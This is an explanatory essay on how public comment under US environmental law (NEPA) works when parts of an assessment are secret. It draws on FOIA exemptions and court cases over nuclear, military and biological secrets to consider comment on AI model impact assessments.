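# Public comment on AI impact statements when model details are secret or dangerous to publish

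## How public comment works under NEPA, and two reasons for secrecy

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency writes an environmental impact statement, which describes what the project would do, which harms it could not avoid, and what the agency might do instead. For most of the law's history, agencies published a draft of the statement, accepted criticism from anyone during a public comment stage, and printed their replies in the final version. By 2011, 191 countries had their own environmental assessment rules or had signed up to an international process.

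Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) also assess what their products might do before releasing them, and some scholars and advocates want the public to have a similar right to criticize those assessments. But the details of how a company built a model are often trade secrets, and some findings about what a model can do, such as a reliable way around its safeguards, would help people misuse it. People cannot usefully criticize a passage they have not read, so the question is how much of public comment is still possible when part of the assessment stays secret. Agencies faced this problem with weapons, laboratories and pesticides long before AI.

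### From notice to court

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office that NEPA created, set out the classic procedure in binding regulations in 1978. CEQ has since withdrawn the regulations, but people who propose a NEPA for algorithms still have that procedure in mind.

NEPA applies to federal actions, which are plans and projects that a federal agency carries out, pays for or has to approve. A private transmission line is therefore covered if its builder needs a federal permit. Most projects begin with an environmental assessment, which is shorter than a full environmental impact statement. If the agency concludes from the assessment that the effects will be minimal, it issues a "finding of no significant impact" and the process ends. Otherwise it publishes a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and begins scoping, in which officials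 and the public work out which effects and alternatives the statement should cover.

The agency then writes the draft. The statute lists what it must contain, and *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, reproduces the original list: the effects of the action, its unavoidable harms, the alternatives, the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources it would permanently use up. Drafts tend to be long. The median draft was 475 pages before appendices in a sample of 27 California water and energy projects from *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* (Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa, 2019). The public typically had 45 days to respond.

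The next step is mostly clerical. Staff have to organize the letters and summarize the concerns in them before specialists can answer. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025), which describes a language-model tool built for this work at a US national laboratory, calls the existing process tedious and labor-intensive. Some agencies use spreadsheets, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its own software. Comment writers now use generative AI too, which adds to the volume of comments.

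The 1978 regulations required the agency to respond to comments. It could change an alternative, study a new one, improve its analysis, correct a fact, or explain why the comment deserved no further response. The agency included its replies in the final statement. After a wait, typically of 30 days, it issued a record of decision that gave the option it had chosen, its reasons, and any measures it would take to reduce the harm.

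The Supreme Court settled in 1980 that NEPA does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option, so an agency can publish a statement predicting serious harm and still approve the project. Opponents can sue, arguing that the agency failed to write a required statement or that the one it wrote was inadequate. According to the ACUS guide, agencies frequently lost such suits, and judges then halted the project until the agency had done the paperwork properly. The threat of such a suit gave commenters much of their leverage.

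### What comment does

The simplest use of public comment is to correct facts. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) acknowledges that people who live on or beside the land may know things about it that nobody else does.

Public comment also forces the agency to give a reasoned reply. An official who would rather ignore an awkward objection has to answer it in writing, in the agency's name, where the objector and everyone else can judge the answer.

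Finally, comment builds a record that a court can review. Judges in NEPA cases generally look only at the documents the agency had before it, which include the comments and replies. They usually won't consider an objection that nobody raised at the time. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to consider a complaint about missing alternatives because the challengers had not raised those alternatives with the agency when they could have. *COVID-19 pediatric vaccine authorization, FDA authority, and individual misperception of risk* quotes E. Donald Elliott's argument that comment has become "primarily a method for compiling a record for judicial review", though he was writing about federal rulemaking rather than NEPA.

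Secrecy harms some of these functions more than others. Outsiders cannot correct factual claims they cannot see, so the first function is lost immediately. An agency can still have a duty to reply to comments, although a reply that relies on hidden evidence is hard to check. The record for a court may be the least affected, since a judge can read sealed papers in private even when the person suing cannot.

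### Evidence that comments change decisions

*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It examined 108 impact statement processes spanning 22 years to see whether the agency had changed its plans and whether it credited public comments as the reason.

| What the agency changed | Statements with the change | Of these, agency credited comments |
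|---|---|---|
| The alternatives under study | 78 of 108 | 69 |
| The plan for reducing harm | 45 of 108 | 45 |
| Its preferred alternative | 21 of 104 | 21 |

Two of the study's summary percentages do not match these counts. Stava and colleagues report that comments led to substantive changes in 62% of cases, but by the counts, changes to alternatives alone occurred in 64%. They also report an entirely new preferred alternative in 11% of cases, but the count is 21 out of 104, or 20%. The counts seem safer to rely on.

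A bigger worry is that the agencies themselves decided which changes to credit to comments. An agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to say that it listened, and the study has no comparison group of projects that went through the same process without comment. Still, the changes were real, and an agency could have explained them in other ways. Agencies did not credit comments for nine of the 78 changes to alternatives.

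Ulibarri and colleagues used a different method and got a much less encouraging result. For their 27 California projects, whose final statements were issued between 2012 and 2017, they trained a classifier to sort sentences into seven topics, including water, habitat and climate change. They reasoned that if officials took comments seriously, the topics the public cared about should take up a larger share of the final statement than of the draft. They found no substantive shift between draft and final statements.

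That measure is fairly crude. Moving a pipeline away from a wetland could matter a great deal without changing the proportions of the text. The researchers also left out appendices, where agencies usually print their replies, and they acknowledge that they measured the breadth of attention and not its depth. The two studies are therefore compatible. Together they suggest that comments often alter a project's design but rarely alter what the document is about.

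Research on rulemaking, where agencies take comments on proposed regulations, helps show which comments work. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* describes an analysis of about 1,000 letter-writing campaigns on 21 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed between 2012 and 2016. The agency responded to most of the comments, but the campaigns did not produce substantive changes. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies changed something on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests for a different policy succeeded significantly less often. Objections to a rule's legal basis drew much more detailed replies than other comments but seldom led to a change in policy, which roughly fits Elliott's view.

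Rulemaking and NEPA review are different processes, but the pattern suggests that the number of comments matters little and that a comment has its best chance when it gives officials something specific to fix. If so, withholding technical detail does more harm than the number of missing pages would indicate, because specific comments depend on that detail.

### What remains of the comment stage

Congress, the White House, the agencies and the Supreme Court have all narrowed NEPA since 2023, but the first of these changes, the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, also put public comment into the statute for the first time. An agency that issues a notice of intent must now ask for comment on alternatives, effects and relevant studies. The act also gives agencies two years to finish an impact statement, limits the statement to 150 pages (300 for extraordinarily complex projects), and lets a project's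 sponsor sue over a missed deadline.

The statute had never required a published draft, a comment period on it or a set list of ways to reply to comments. These came from regulations by the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which rested on an order that President Carter signed in 1977. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) concluded that CEQ had no authority to bind other agencies without the order. The withdrawal of the regulations took effect on April 11, 2025, and became final in January 2026.

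Most large departments issued replacement procedures around the start of July 2025. Most of the new procedures no longer specifically require agencies to publish a draft statement and invite comment on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Agencies Issue New NEPA Procedures in Response to Executive Order 14154*. Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Agencies Overhaul Longstanding NEPA Regulations* notes that some agencies kept only the public input that the statute requires, and Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Administration Issues New Revised Permitting Rules* reported that the Department of Agriculture would stop publishing drafts altogether.

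The Department of the Interior, which manages much of the country's public land, has explained its choice in the most detail. Its handbook lets a bureau decide whether to release a draft when that "may assist" the bureau's work. The department argues that Congress chose one point for compulsory comment, and that adding others could make the two-year deadline harder to meet. The argument has some merit, since the median statement from 2021 to 2024 took 2.4 years by CEQ's figures, already over the limit. The department adds that its bureaus have regularly sought comment on drafts since the change, citing timber, oil and gas, road and campground projects. But these examples are environmental assessments, the shorter kind of study, and bureaus can still choose not to invite comment.

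The department has gone further for some energy projects. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *NEPA — Department of the Interior* describes emergency arrangements from April 2025 under which officials aim to finish an impact statement within 28 days and any comment period is optional. Two environmental groups are challenging the department's new procedures in federal court in California. In April 2026 they added claims that the final rule reduces public participation and that the department failed to answer comments on the interim version.

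Public comments did little to preserve the comment stage. CEQ received about 108,385 submissions on the withdrawal of its NEPA rules, of which about 90,123 were form letters and about 457 were unique. CEQ made no changes in response. Interior received about 6,600 submissions, mostly copies of two letters. Interior did restore formal rules on how state, local and tribal governments take part in reviews, after commenters objected to losing them.

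The remaining change concerns the courts. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board responsible for railways had produced an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court still threw out the approval because, according to SCOTUSblog, it thought the board should also have examined the effects of oil drilling in the basin and refining on the Gulf Coast. On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices, held that judges owe agencies substantial deference on what a statement covers and in how much detail. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Ruling Clarifies NEPA Scope and Applicable Judicial Deference* quotes his one-word summary of the governing principle, "Deference". The Court added that a flaw in a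 statement does not necessarily invalidate a project's approval. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling will matter. A panel in the Environmental Law Reporter heard that reactions ranged from "not much" to the view that it had turned the field upside down. At the least, it weakens the threat of a lawsuit if an agency disregards a good comment.

So the only public comment that NEPA itself now guarantees comes before the agency writes its impact statement. This timing eases the secrecy problem, since a notice of intent contains few findings to hide, but it also leaves outsiders with no right to check the findings once they exist.

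As of December 2026, no US law appears to require an impact statement with public comment before a company trains or releases an AI model. NEPA applies to major federal actions, which since 2023 the statute has defined as actions under substantial federal control and responsibility, and a company spending its own money needs no general federal license to train a model. A data center on federal land could trigger a review, but it would cover matters like water, power and habitat. Even federal involvement in the model itself might not bring the model's capabilities under review. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that regulators did not have to weigh the fears of people living near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, because NEPA covers effects that follow closely from a change in the physical environment. A model's skill at breaking into computers would be hard to count as that kind of effect.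 California requires large AI developers to publish safety documents but does not give the public a draft to comment on.

### Trade secrets and information hazards

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes steps to protect. A recipe that every rival already uses does not qualify, and neither does one that its owner leaves on a public website. For an AI developer, trade secrets might include the mix of training data, the design of the network or the methods that made training cheaper.

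An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) describes several types. The risk can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or from a general idea, because knowing that something is possible tells people what to try. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which drawing attention to facts that are already available causes harm. Deleting hazardous data from an assessment may therefore leave the hazardous idea in the text, and a conspicuous deletion can itself draw attention.

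Trade secrets and information hazards differ mainly in whom publication harms. The owner of a published trade secret loses sales, and a court can estimate the loss and order someone to pay for it. Publishing a hazardous finding harms third parties, who may be numerous and unknown in advance, and compensation cannot reverse a harm such as an epidemic.

The two reasons for secrecy also differ in how long they last. A trade secret has no fixed term, but in a fast-moving industry it tends to lose value as rivals catch up or the product goes out of date, so an official can reasonably ask a company to accept publication after some years. Hazardous information may never become safe to publish. A software flaw largely stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the repair, but there is no such repair for a method of making a pathogen more transmissible.

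The two reasons for secrecy can be hard to separate in practice. A test result showing that a model's safeguards fail easily could help attackers and also embarrass the company that sells the model. Embarrassment is not a trade secret and is a poor reason on its own to withhold anything, but the company may be the only party that knows whether it is trying to avoid embarrassment or prevent attacks. It also has an incentive to describe commercial secrets as dangerous, because claims of danger are harder for outsiders to challenge.

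Officials have several ways to publish part of an assessment. Redaction means removing passages from a document and publishing the rest. Readers can usually see where the gaps are and can object to them. A confidential annex is a separate, unpublished part of the assessment for officials or other approved readers. It keeps the public text readable but can leave the public unsure what is missing. In a restricted-access review, a small group bound to secrecy examines the full material and then reports in public. This can recover some of the fact-checking that the public would have done through open comment, if the group is independent and has the right expertise.

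### What the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold

NEPA has no secrecy rules of its own. It makes impact statements public "as provided by" the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which opens federal records to anyone who asks and lists nine exemptions. Four of them bear most directly on partly secret assessments:

- Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defense or foreign policy, and so governs military material in NEPA reviews.
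- Exemption 3 covers information that some other statute orders or allows an agency to keep secret.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else.
- Exemption 5 covers internal government papers that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain, including drafts and advice that came before a decision.

Exemption 5 matters more now that publishing a draft statement is optional. If a citizen asks for an unpublished draft, the agency may well withhold it as part of its private deliberations.

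The Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for trade secrets but none specifically for information hazards. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy tried to withhold maps showing how far an explosion at a weapons depot in Washington State might reach, arguing that they could help an attacker. It relied on an exemption for internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. It accepted that the Navy's concern was serious but told it to look to other exemptions or to Congress. To withhold a dangerous finding about an AI model, a federal agency would likewise have to classify the finding, point to a statute that protects it, or show that it fits some other exemption, such as the one for law enforcement records.

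FOIA also requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret parts, a duty lawyers call segregability. One dangerous paragraph therefore does not justify withholding a whole report. FOIA covers only records that a federal agency holds, so it does not cover a safety assessment that never leaves the company.

### Five questions for any partly secret assessment

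Arrangements for handling secrecy differ in their details, but five questions cover most of what matters to an outside critic. FOIA and NEPA provide a useful baseline for each question.

1. Who decides what to withhold? Under FOIA the agency holding the record decides first. A company that supplied confidential business information usually gets notice and a chance to object to its release, and a judge has the last word if the requester sues.

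2. Must they justify it? In court, yes. The burden is on the agency, which normally files a list describing each thing it has withheld and the exemption it relies on. Since 2016 it has also had to show, for most exemptions, that it can foresee harm from disclosure.

3. Does the secrecy end? That depends on the reason for it. Most classified records of historical value become public after 25 years, with exceptions, and the protection for internal deliberations also runs out at 25 years. Exemption 4 has no expiry date.

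4. Who sees the full version? Officials with a need for it do, and a judge may read the withheld passages in private. The person who asked for the record generally may not.

5. Can outsiders comment, and must anyone answer them? FOIA gives access and nothing more. NEPA under the 1978 regulations gave the public both a draft to criticize and a right to a reply. The statute now guarantees an invitation to comment on the notice of intent, and its text contains no express duty to answer what people send in.

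## Military and nuclear secrets in environmental reviews: Hawaii and Diablo Canyon

NEPA has no exemption for national defense. *The Application of NEPA to Nuclear Weapons Production, Storage, and Testing* (Sauber, 1984) found that courts in the 1970s generally required the armed forces to follow the law, although some judges declined to interfere when a project involved chemical or nuclear weapons. Two later disputes, one over a Navy weapons depot in Hawaii and the other over used reactor fuel at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant on the California coast, settled much of what an agency owes the public when part of its review is secret.

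The two agencies withheld different kinds of information. In Hawaii, the Navy would not say whether there was a nuclear project, much as a company might not say whether it is training a new model. At Diablo Canyon, everyone knew about the project, but the government withheld the ways someone might attack it, which is closer to withholding the results of tests on how people could misuse a model.

### The depot at West Loch

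In the 1970s the Navy decided to move ammunition and weapons from several places on Oahu to its West Loch depot, where it would build 48 earth-covered storage bunkers. It concluded in a short assessment that the construction would not significantly affect the environment, so it did not prepare a full impact statement. According to Sauber, the assessment did not mention nuclear weapons. The Navy later agreed in court that the bunkers could hold nuclear weapons, but its rules forbade staff to confirm or deny that any were there.

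Catholic Action of Hawaii and other local plaintiffs sued in March 1978. They pointed out that West Loch was close to three air facilities and said the Navy had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident, the effect one would have on the people of Hawaii, and the radiation from stored weapons. Their worry about aircraft accidents was reasonable, since the Navy accepted in court a list of past mishaps that included a 1968 B-52 bomber crash that contaminated part of Greenland.

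In 1978 the Navy wrote a separate study of nuclear weapons storage, but it covered storage in general and named no site, so the plaintiffs could learn little from it about a depot near airports. The study listed "None" under the heading for unavoidable harms.

The trial judge ruled that the Navy had done as much as secrecy allowed. In 1980 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Hawaii, California and other western states, disagreed and ordered what was later called a "hypothetical" impact statement. The Navy would assess what could happen if it stored nuclear weapons at West Loch, without saying whether it meant to. The judges reasoned that the Navy had already admitted the magazines could hold such weapons, so a study of the consequences would reveal nothing new. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Catholic Action of Haw./Peace Educ. Project v. Brown* (1980), they also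 noted that the Navy's own rules let it classify only the sensitive parts of a statement.

A similar compromise might work for AI. A developer could assess the effects of releasing a model with certain abilities without revealing whether it has such a model.

### Why the Supreme Court rejected the hypothetical statement

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the order in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). All nine justices agreed on the result, and Justice Rehnquist wrote the opinion for seven of them.

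Rehnquist argued mainly that under NEPA, FOIA governs what must be published, and that FOIA's first exemption covered nearly all information about nuclear weapons storage because it was classified. If the Navy had written a real impact statement about storing nuclear weapons at West Loch, it could have kept that statement secret. Rehnquist saw no basis for making the Navy write a substitute solely for the public to read.

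He also held that the plaintiffs had not shown that the Navy was required to write a statement. An agency must write one when it proposes an action, and building a bunker that can hold nuclear weapons is not a proposal to store them there. Whether the Navy had proposed to store them was secret, so the plaintiffs could not get the proof they needed to win.

Later courts have relied most on the opinion's account of NEPA's two aims, which are to make officials consider the environment before they decide and to inform the public. Rehnquist wrote that these aims are compatible but "not necessarily coextensive," so an agency may have to do the analysis even when it can publish none of it. If the Navy did propose to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it had to consider the environmental consequences, and the Defense Department's rules could "fairly be read" to require an impact statement for internal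 use only.

But Rehnquist then concluded that the Navy's compliance with NEPA was "beyond judicial scrutiny" in this case. He cited a nineteenth-century ruling that courts should not hear a lawsuit if trying it would inevitably expose confidential matters.

The argument from FOIA is hard to fault for existing secrets but less convincing against the hypothetical statement, which the appeals court had designed to contain no secrets. Rehnquist relied on earlier cases holding that FOIA does not require agencies to create documents. Justice Blackmun replied in a footnote that NEPA is different because its purpose is to force agencies to act.

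### Blackmun's version of the rule

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed that the Navy should win but thought the law was simpler than the majority made it. In his view, an agency that proposes a major project with significant environmental effects must prepare an impact statement, however secret the project is. The agency need not publish classified material, and it may conceal the statement's existence if disclosing that would reveal a secret. But it must release any unclassified material it can separate from the rest.

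He thought the majority had been too vague about the duty to prepare a statement. The Defense Department's own rules stated plainly that classification did not exempt a project from NEPA. He also thought the majority had neglected the duty to release whatever could be separated from the classified material, since informing the public remains one of the law's purposes even when some documents are classified. He saw no need to bar courts from reviewing the Navy's compliance, because FOIA's exemption was enough to decide the case.

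Under Rehnquist's approach, an agency can keep a sufficiently secret project entirely out of public view. Blackmun's approach withholds only particular facts and passages, so critics can read the rest and argue that the agency has withheld too much. An AI law could adopt either approach, but Blackmun's would give the public much more to comment on.

### What remains when no court can check

Under the Hawaii ruling, the Navy decided what to withhold, following classification standards set by the President, and did not have to show a court that it had assessed the nuclear risk. The ruling set no date for the secrecy to end. Only cleared officials could read any full assessment, and nobody else could usefully comment on a project that the Navy would not acknowledge.

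The duty to assess the risk still had some force, because officials who take legal duties seriously might do the work without the threat of a lawsuit. NEPA also makes impact statements available to the President and CEQ, so someone outside the Navy could in principle read a secret one. But the public could not learn whether the Navy had written one. McChesney (1982), in *Nuclear Weapons and "Secret" Impact Statements*, read the ruling to mean that courts cannot order a statement when national security prevents an agency from admitting or denying that it has a proposal.

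Other judges soon applied the ruling in that way. *Amber Waves of Grain* (Stanton, 2016) describes *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982), in which a federal court in California refused to review the Navy's failure to write an impact statement about another site that might hold nuclear weapons. In a case about a planned Navy port in New York Harbor, the plaintiffs suggested, as a compromise, that the judge read any secret assessment in private and decide whether it was good enough. The trial judge refused, reasoning that even the outcome could indirectly confirm whether the Navy would keep nuclear weapons there. An appeals court upheld the result in 1989 for different reasons.

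The trial judge had a point, because an order telling the Navy to improve its secret statement would reveal that the statement existed. A judge could perhaps give such an order under seal and publicly dismiss the case whatever the documents contained, but the plaintiffs would then have to trust a process whose result they could not see.

An earlier dispute shows why someone outside the agency should be able to check its impact statements. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the country's nuclear tests, published an impact statement for a five-megaton underground explosion on Amchitka Island in Alaska. Opponents sued, arguing that the commission had left secret government studies out of the review. Late in the case, a court ordered the release of some of the studies, and Sauber reports that they indicated a more severe environmental threat than the published statement did.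 The commission carried out the test anyway. The judges were able to examine the evidence behind the test because the plan for it was public knowledge. After the Hawaii ruling, judges may not be able to do this if the project itself is secret.

Several scholars proposed ways to restore some outside review. Mendelsohn's *In Camera Review of Classified Environmental Impact Statements* (1996) argued that judges should read the secret documents in private, checking first that a FOIA exemption applied and then that the assessment was adequate. Stephen Dycus, a law professor, suggested a special court like the one that approves foreign intelligence surveillance, or an independent environmental attorney with a security clearance who could bring cases on behalf of the public. Stanton considers these reforms unnecessary because judges in later cases were able to review partly secret assessments. But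 the government had acknowledged the projects in those cases, so they don't solve the problem in Hawaii.

### Diablo Canyon and the risk of attack

Pacific Gas and Electric, which owned Diablo Canyon, was running out of room for used fuel. On December 21, 2001, it applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, for permission to store the fuel in up to 140 steel and concrete casks on outdoor pads. The September 11 attacks had happened three months earlier. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local nonprofit, asked the NRC to study what a terrorist attack on the casks would do to the environment. The Sierra Club and a local citizen joined the request.

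The NRC refused. In a 26-page environmental assessment published in October 2003, it found that the project would have no significant impact. The California Energy Commission had complained that a draft contained nothing about sabotage. The NRC replied that an environmental review was the wrong place to consider terrorism, that its staff dealt with security separately, and that it could not release the details of security measures.

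The Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) rejected all four of the NRC's reasons for leaving attacks out of its environmental review. One was that an attack was too remote and speculative to count as a consequence of the agency's decision. The judges found this hard to reconcile with the "top to bottom" security review that the NRC was conducting. The agency had also required nuclear plants since 1977 to prepare for an attack by a force of specified size, training and weapons.

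The NRC had also said that nobody could calculate the chance of an attack. The court answered that NEPA does not require a number. The agency could still study the likely methods of attack, the weak points of the site and the amount of radioactive material that might escape, and it already did so for other purposes. This answer would be useful for AI, where nobody can calculate the chance that a particular person will misuse a model. The NRC also objected that the group wanted a worst-case analysis, which NEPA no longer requires. The judges said the group had asked for the range of likely effects, not the most extreme one.

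The NRC's remaining argument was that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security questions. The court used the Hawaii case against it, because even there the Navy had to consider the environmental effects of anything it proposed. The court concluded that security might justify changing some of NEPA's procedures but did not create "some kind of NEPA waiver."

The court also pointed out that members of the public who cannot read an agency's secret findings may still have information to give the agency. The NRC had not explained why it would not consider what Mothers for Peace wanted to contribute. A similar rule for AI would let outside researchers submit attack methods or evidence of harm even if they could not see a developer's own results.

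Courts disagree about whether agencies must study attacks. In 2009 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court for several eastern states, ruled against New Jersey, which wanted the NRC to consider an airborne attack before renewing the license of the Oyster Creek nuclear plant. According to FindLaw's *New Jersey Dept. of Envtl. Prot. v. US Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n* (2009), the court found that renewing the license did not have a close enough causal connection to the effects of an attack, and that the NRC had already addressed those effects in any case. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) called this a circuit split, which means the law differs between regions of the country. The Supreme Court had declined to review the California ruling in 2007, and the NRC kept arguing elsewhere that NEPA did not require it to study terrorism.

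This disagreement could affect an AI impact statement more than any rule about secrecy. If harm by a malicious outsider does not count as an effect of releasing a model, the developer has no duty to assess misuse, and there are no findings to argue about. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies, which probably makes it easier for an agency to defend leaving attacks out.

Even in the Ninth Circuit, agencies have met the duty to analyze terrorist attacks without much difficulty. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the court accepted the Energy Department's analysis of a terrorist attack on a biology laboratory at Livermore, California. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), it accepted the Navy's analysis of an attack on a site in downtown San Diego.

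### What the NRC published and what it withheld

After losing in 2006, the NRC published a new draft assessment in May 2007 and a final version that August, again finding no significant impact. The public could read that the staff had considered "plausible" threats, including a large aircraft impact and a ground assault, and that the nearest resident would probably receive a radiation dose well below 5 rem even in the most severe of these scenarios. The normal annual limit for a US nuclear worker is 5 rem. The assessment gave general reasons for the low figure: the casks were tough, the fuel would not spread easily, and the site was a difficult target for an airliner.

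The NRC withheld the specific attack scenarios and its estimates of how much radioactive material would escape. The staff used both to calculate the radiation dose, so an outside expert could not repeat the calculation or judge whether the staff had chosen the right attacks.

The NRC answered public comments on the draft. It gave reasons in some replies, for instance that it had chosen the scenarios with the help of intelligence agencies. Commenters had to take other replies on trust, such as the statement that the probability of an attack could be "qualitatively assessed to be acceptable."

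Mothers for Peace had more success challenging what the NRC withheld. The group complained that the assessment did not identify its sources, and the agency's commissioners partly agreed. They told the staff to produce a list of the documents it had used and an index giving the FOIA exemption it claimed for each withheld item. The group could then dispute those claims using the index and the public record, and a hearing officer would check the exemptions and whether the list was complete. The index is one of the more useful devices in either case. It lets outsiders see that a document exists without revealing its contents, and it makes the agency give a legal reason for withholding it.

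The group also criticized an analysis it couldn't read. Its members worried that an attacker could ignite the fuel and its zirconium casing, spreading radioactive material over a wide area. They reasoned that the published dose was too small for the NRC to have included such a fire. The inference was sensible, but they could not confirm it. The commissioners declined to hold a hearing on the issue, saying it would require substantial disclosure of secret information. Staff told the commissioners that they knew about this kind of fire and that it did not change their conclusion.

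So the comment reached people who could compare it with the secret analysis, and they said they had considered the comment. That is better than having no right to comment. But the group could not tell whether the staff had studied the fire carefully, and it could not answer a technical argument it had never seen.

### The closed hearing

Mothers for Peace had asked for a closed hearing in which its representatives could examine the sensitive documents under protective conditions. The Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011) accepted that the NRC might have procedures for such hearings and that the group's lawyer and expert might have the right security clearances. But the NRC had refused, saying that further disclosure would not help it decide whether its review was reasonable, and that the risk of spreading the information outweighed any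 benefit "even under protective order."

The court upheld the refusal. NEPA does not require hearings, and the Supreme Court had warned judges in 1978 not to add procedures that are not in the statute. The Atomic Energy Act gives affected people a right to a hearing on a nuclear license, but it does not specify what the hearing must involve. The group argued that the two laws together entitled it to see the documents, but the judges thought neither law did. They also observed that the Hawaii ruling had not distinguished between the general public and the parties to a case.

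The group may have weakened its position by not challenging the NRC's FOIA claims in court, because the judges then assumed that the agency had withheld every document properly. The judges doubted that hearings on different attack scenarios would be impracticable, since the agency already had ways of narrowing the issues. But they held that the choice belonged to the NRC, and that the agency had made it reasonably.

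The NRC's concern had some basis, because every additional reader might leak a document or handle it carelessly. But its argument that a closed hearing would not have helped is weaker. The dispute was about which attacks the staff had studied, and an expert who could read the list might have found a gap the staff had missed. The commissioners said they would act as a check on their own staff, but their own licensing decision depended on the work they would be checking.

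The ruling lets an agency choose whether to hold a closed hearing. If lawmakers want cleared outsiders to examine the secret parts of an AI assessment, they would be wise to say so in the statute, because under NEPA a court left that decision to the agency whose work the outsiders wanted to criticize.

### Classified annexes, before and after 2025

Under CEQ's 1978 regulations, impact statements "may be organized so that classified portions can be included as annexes," which allowed agencies to publish the rest.

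According to Stanton's summary, Farris argued in *Mothers for Peace and the need to develop classified NEPA procedures* that useful comment depends on a real dialogue with the agency, which the public cannot have about a section it has not read. He also objected that a classified section leaves the agency to judge its own compliance.

The Navy's plans for a second wharf at Bangor, Washington, where it services the missiles on its Trident submarines, show how this can go wrong. The Navy completely blacked out three appendices in the public version of its impact statement, saying they contained protected nuclear information. After a peace group called Ground Zero sued, the Navy reviewed the appendices again and released one in full and another in part. It still withheld the third, disclosing only that it contained a map of the areas an explosion might affect and a short explanation. The Navy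 said the decisions changed because different reviewers had made different judgments.

More importantly, the lawsuit also revealed that the Defense Department's explosives safety board had refused to accept the risks of building the new wharf so close to the existing one without further study. The Secretary of the Navy had approved the project anyway, and an internal memorandum recorded that decision two days before the final statement came out. The statement mentioned none of this, but it repeatedly relied on the board's safety requirements to justify the Navy's choices and cited them in reply to a member of the public who had asked about explosives.

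The trial judge read the complete documents in private and found that the public had not missed a significant opportunity to comment. Stanton treated this as evidence that the existing system worked. A year later, in *Ground Zero Center v. U.S. Dep't of the Navy* (2017), the Ninth Circuit found that the Navy had broken the law twice, by withholding parts of the appendices without justification and by concealing the safety board's refusal. The legal test was whether the material had qualified for protection when the Navy first withheld it, and the Navy no longer claimed that it had.

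Yet the court also called both errors harmless and let the Navy's approval of the wharf stand. Ground Zero could not show that the hidden parts of the appendices would have changed the decision or the public's ability to take part in it. The judges also thought the risks that worried the safety board were too small for NEPA to cover. They may have been right about this project, but the result gives agencies little reason to redact carefully, because an agency can withhold too much during the comment period, release the material after someone sues, and keep its approval.

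The case also offers some support for the NRC's fear of leaks, although the leak came from the Navy and not from a cleared outsider. The Navy accidentally put sensitive documents on the court's public docket, and the trial judge then restricted what Ground Zero could do with them.

CEQ rescinded its annex rule with the rest of its regulations in 2025, so each agency's own procedures now govern how it organizes a partly classified statement. FOIA still requires agencies to release whatever can reasonably be separated from exempt material, so the public should be able to get much of what would once have been in the main document. But many agencies no longer have to publish a draft, so people may get this material only after the agency decides.

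## Dangerous biology: the Boston laboratory review and the bird flu papers

In 2003 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, agreed to help Boston University build a laboratory for studying some of the world's most dangerous germs. In 2011 two NIH-funded research groups wrote papers on how bird flu could become more contagious. Both cases involved information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. The public could read nearly all of the Boston risk assessments, and outside readers found serious errors in them. The government wanted only approved readers to see the full text of the bird flu papers, but it never managed to set up a system for giving them access.

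### A worst case without a contagious germ

The university chose a site in Boston's densely populated South End. NIH contributed $128 million, according to the National Research Council's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2011). Only 13 percent of the building was for work at biosafety level 4, the highest of four levels, used for germs such as Ebola. That part caused nearly all of the local opposition.

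Under Massachusetts's version of NEPA, a project's developer writes the impact report, anyone may comment on it, and the state's Secretary of Environmental Affairs certifies whether it is adequate. An AI law might well work similarly, with the company that wants to release a model writing the assessment.

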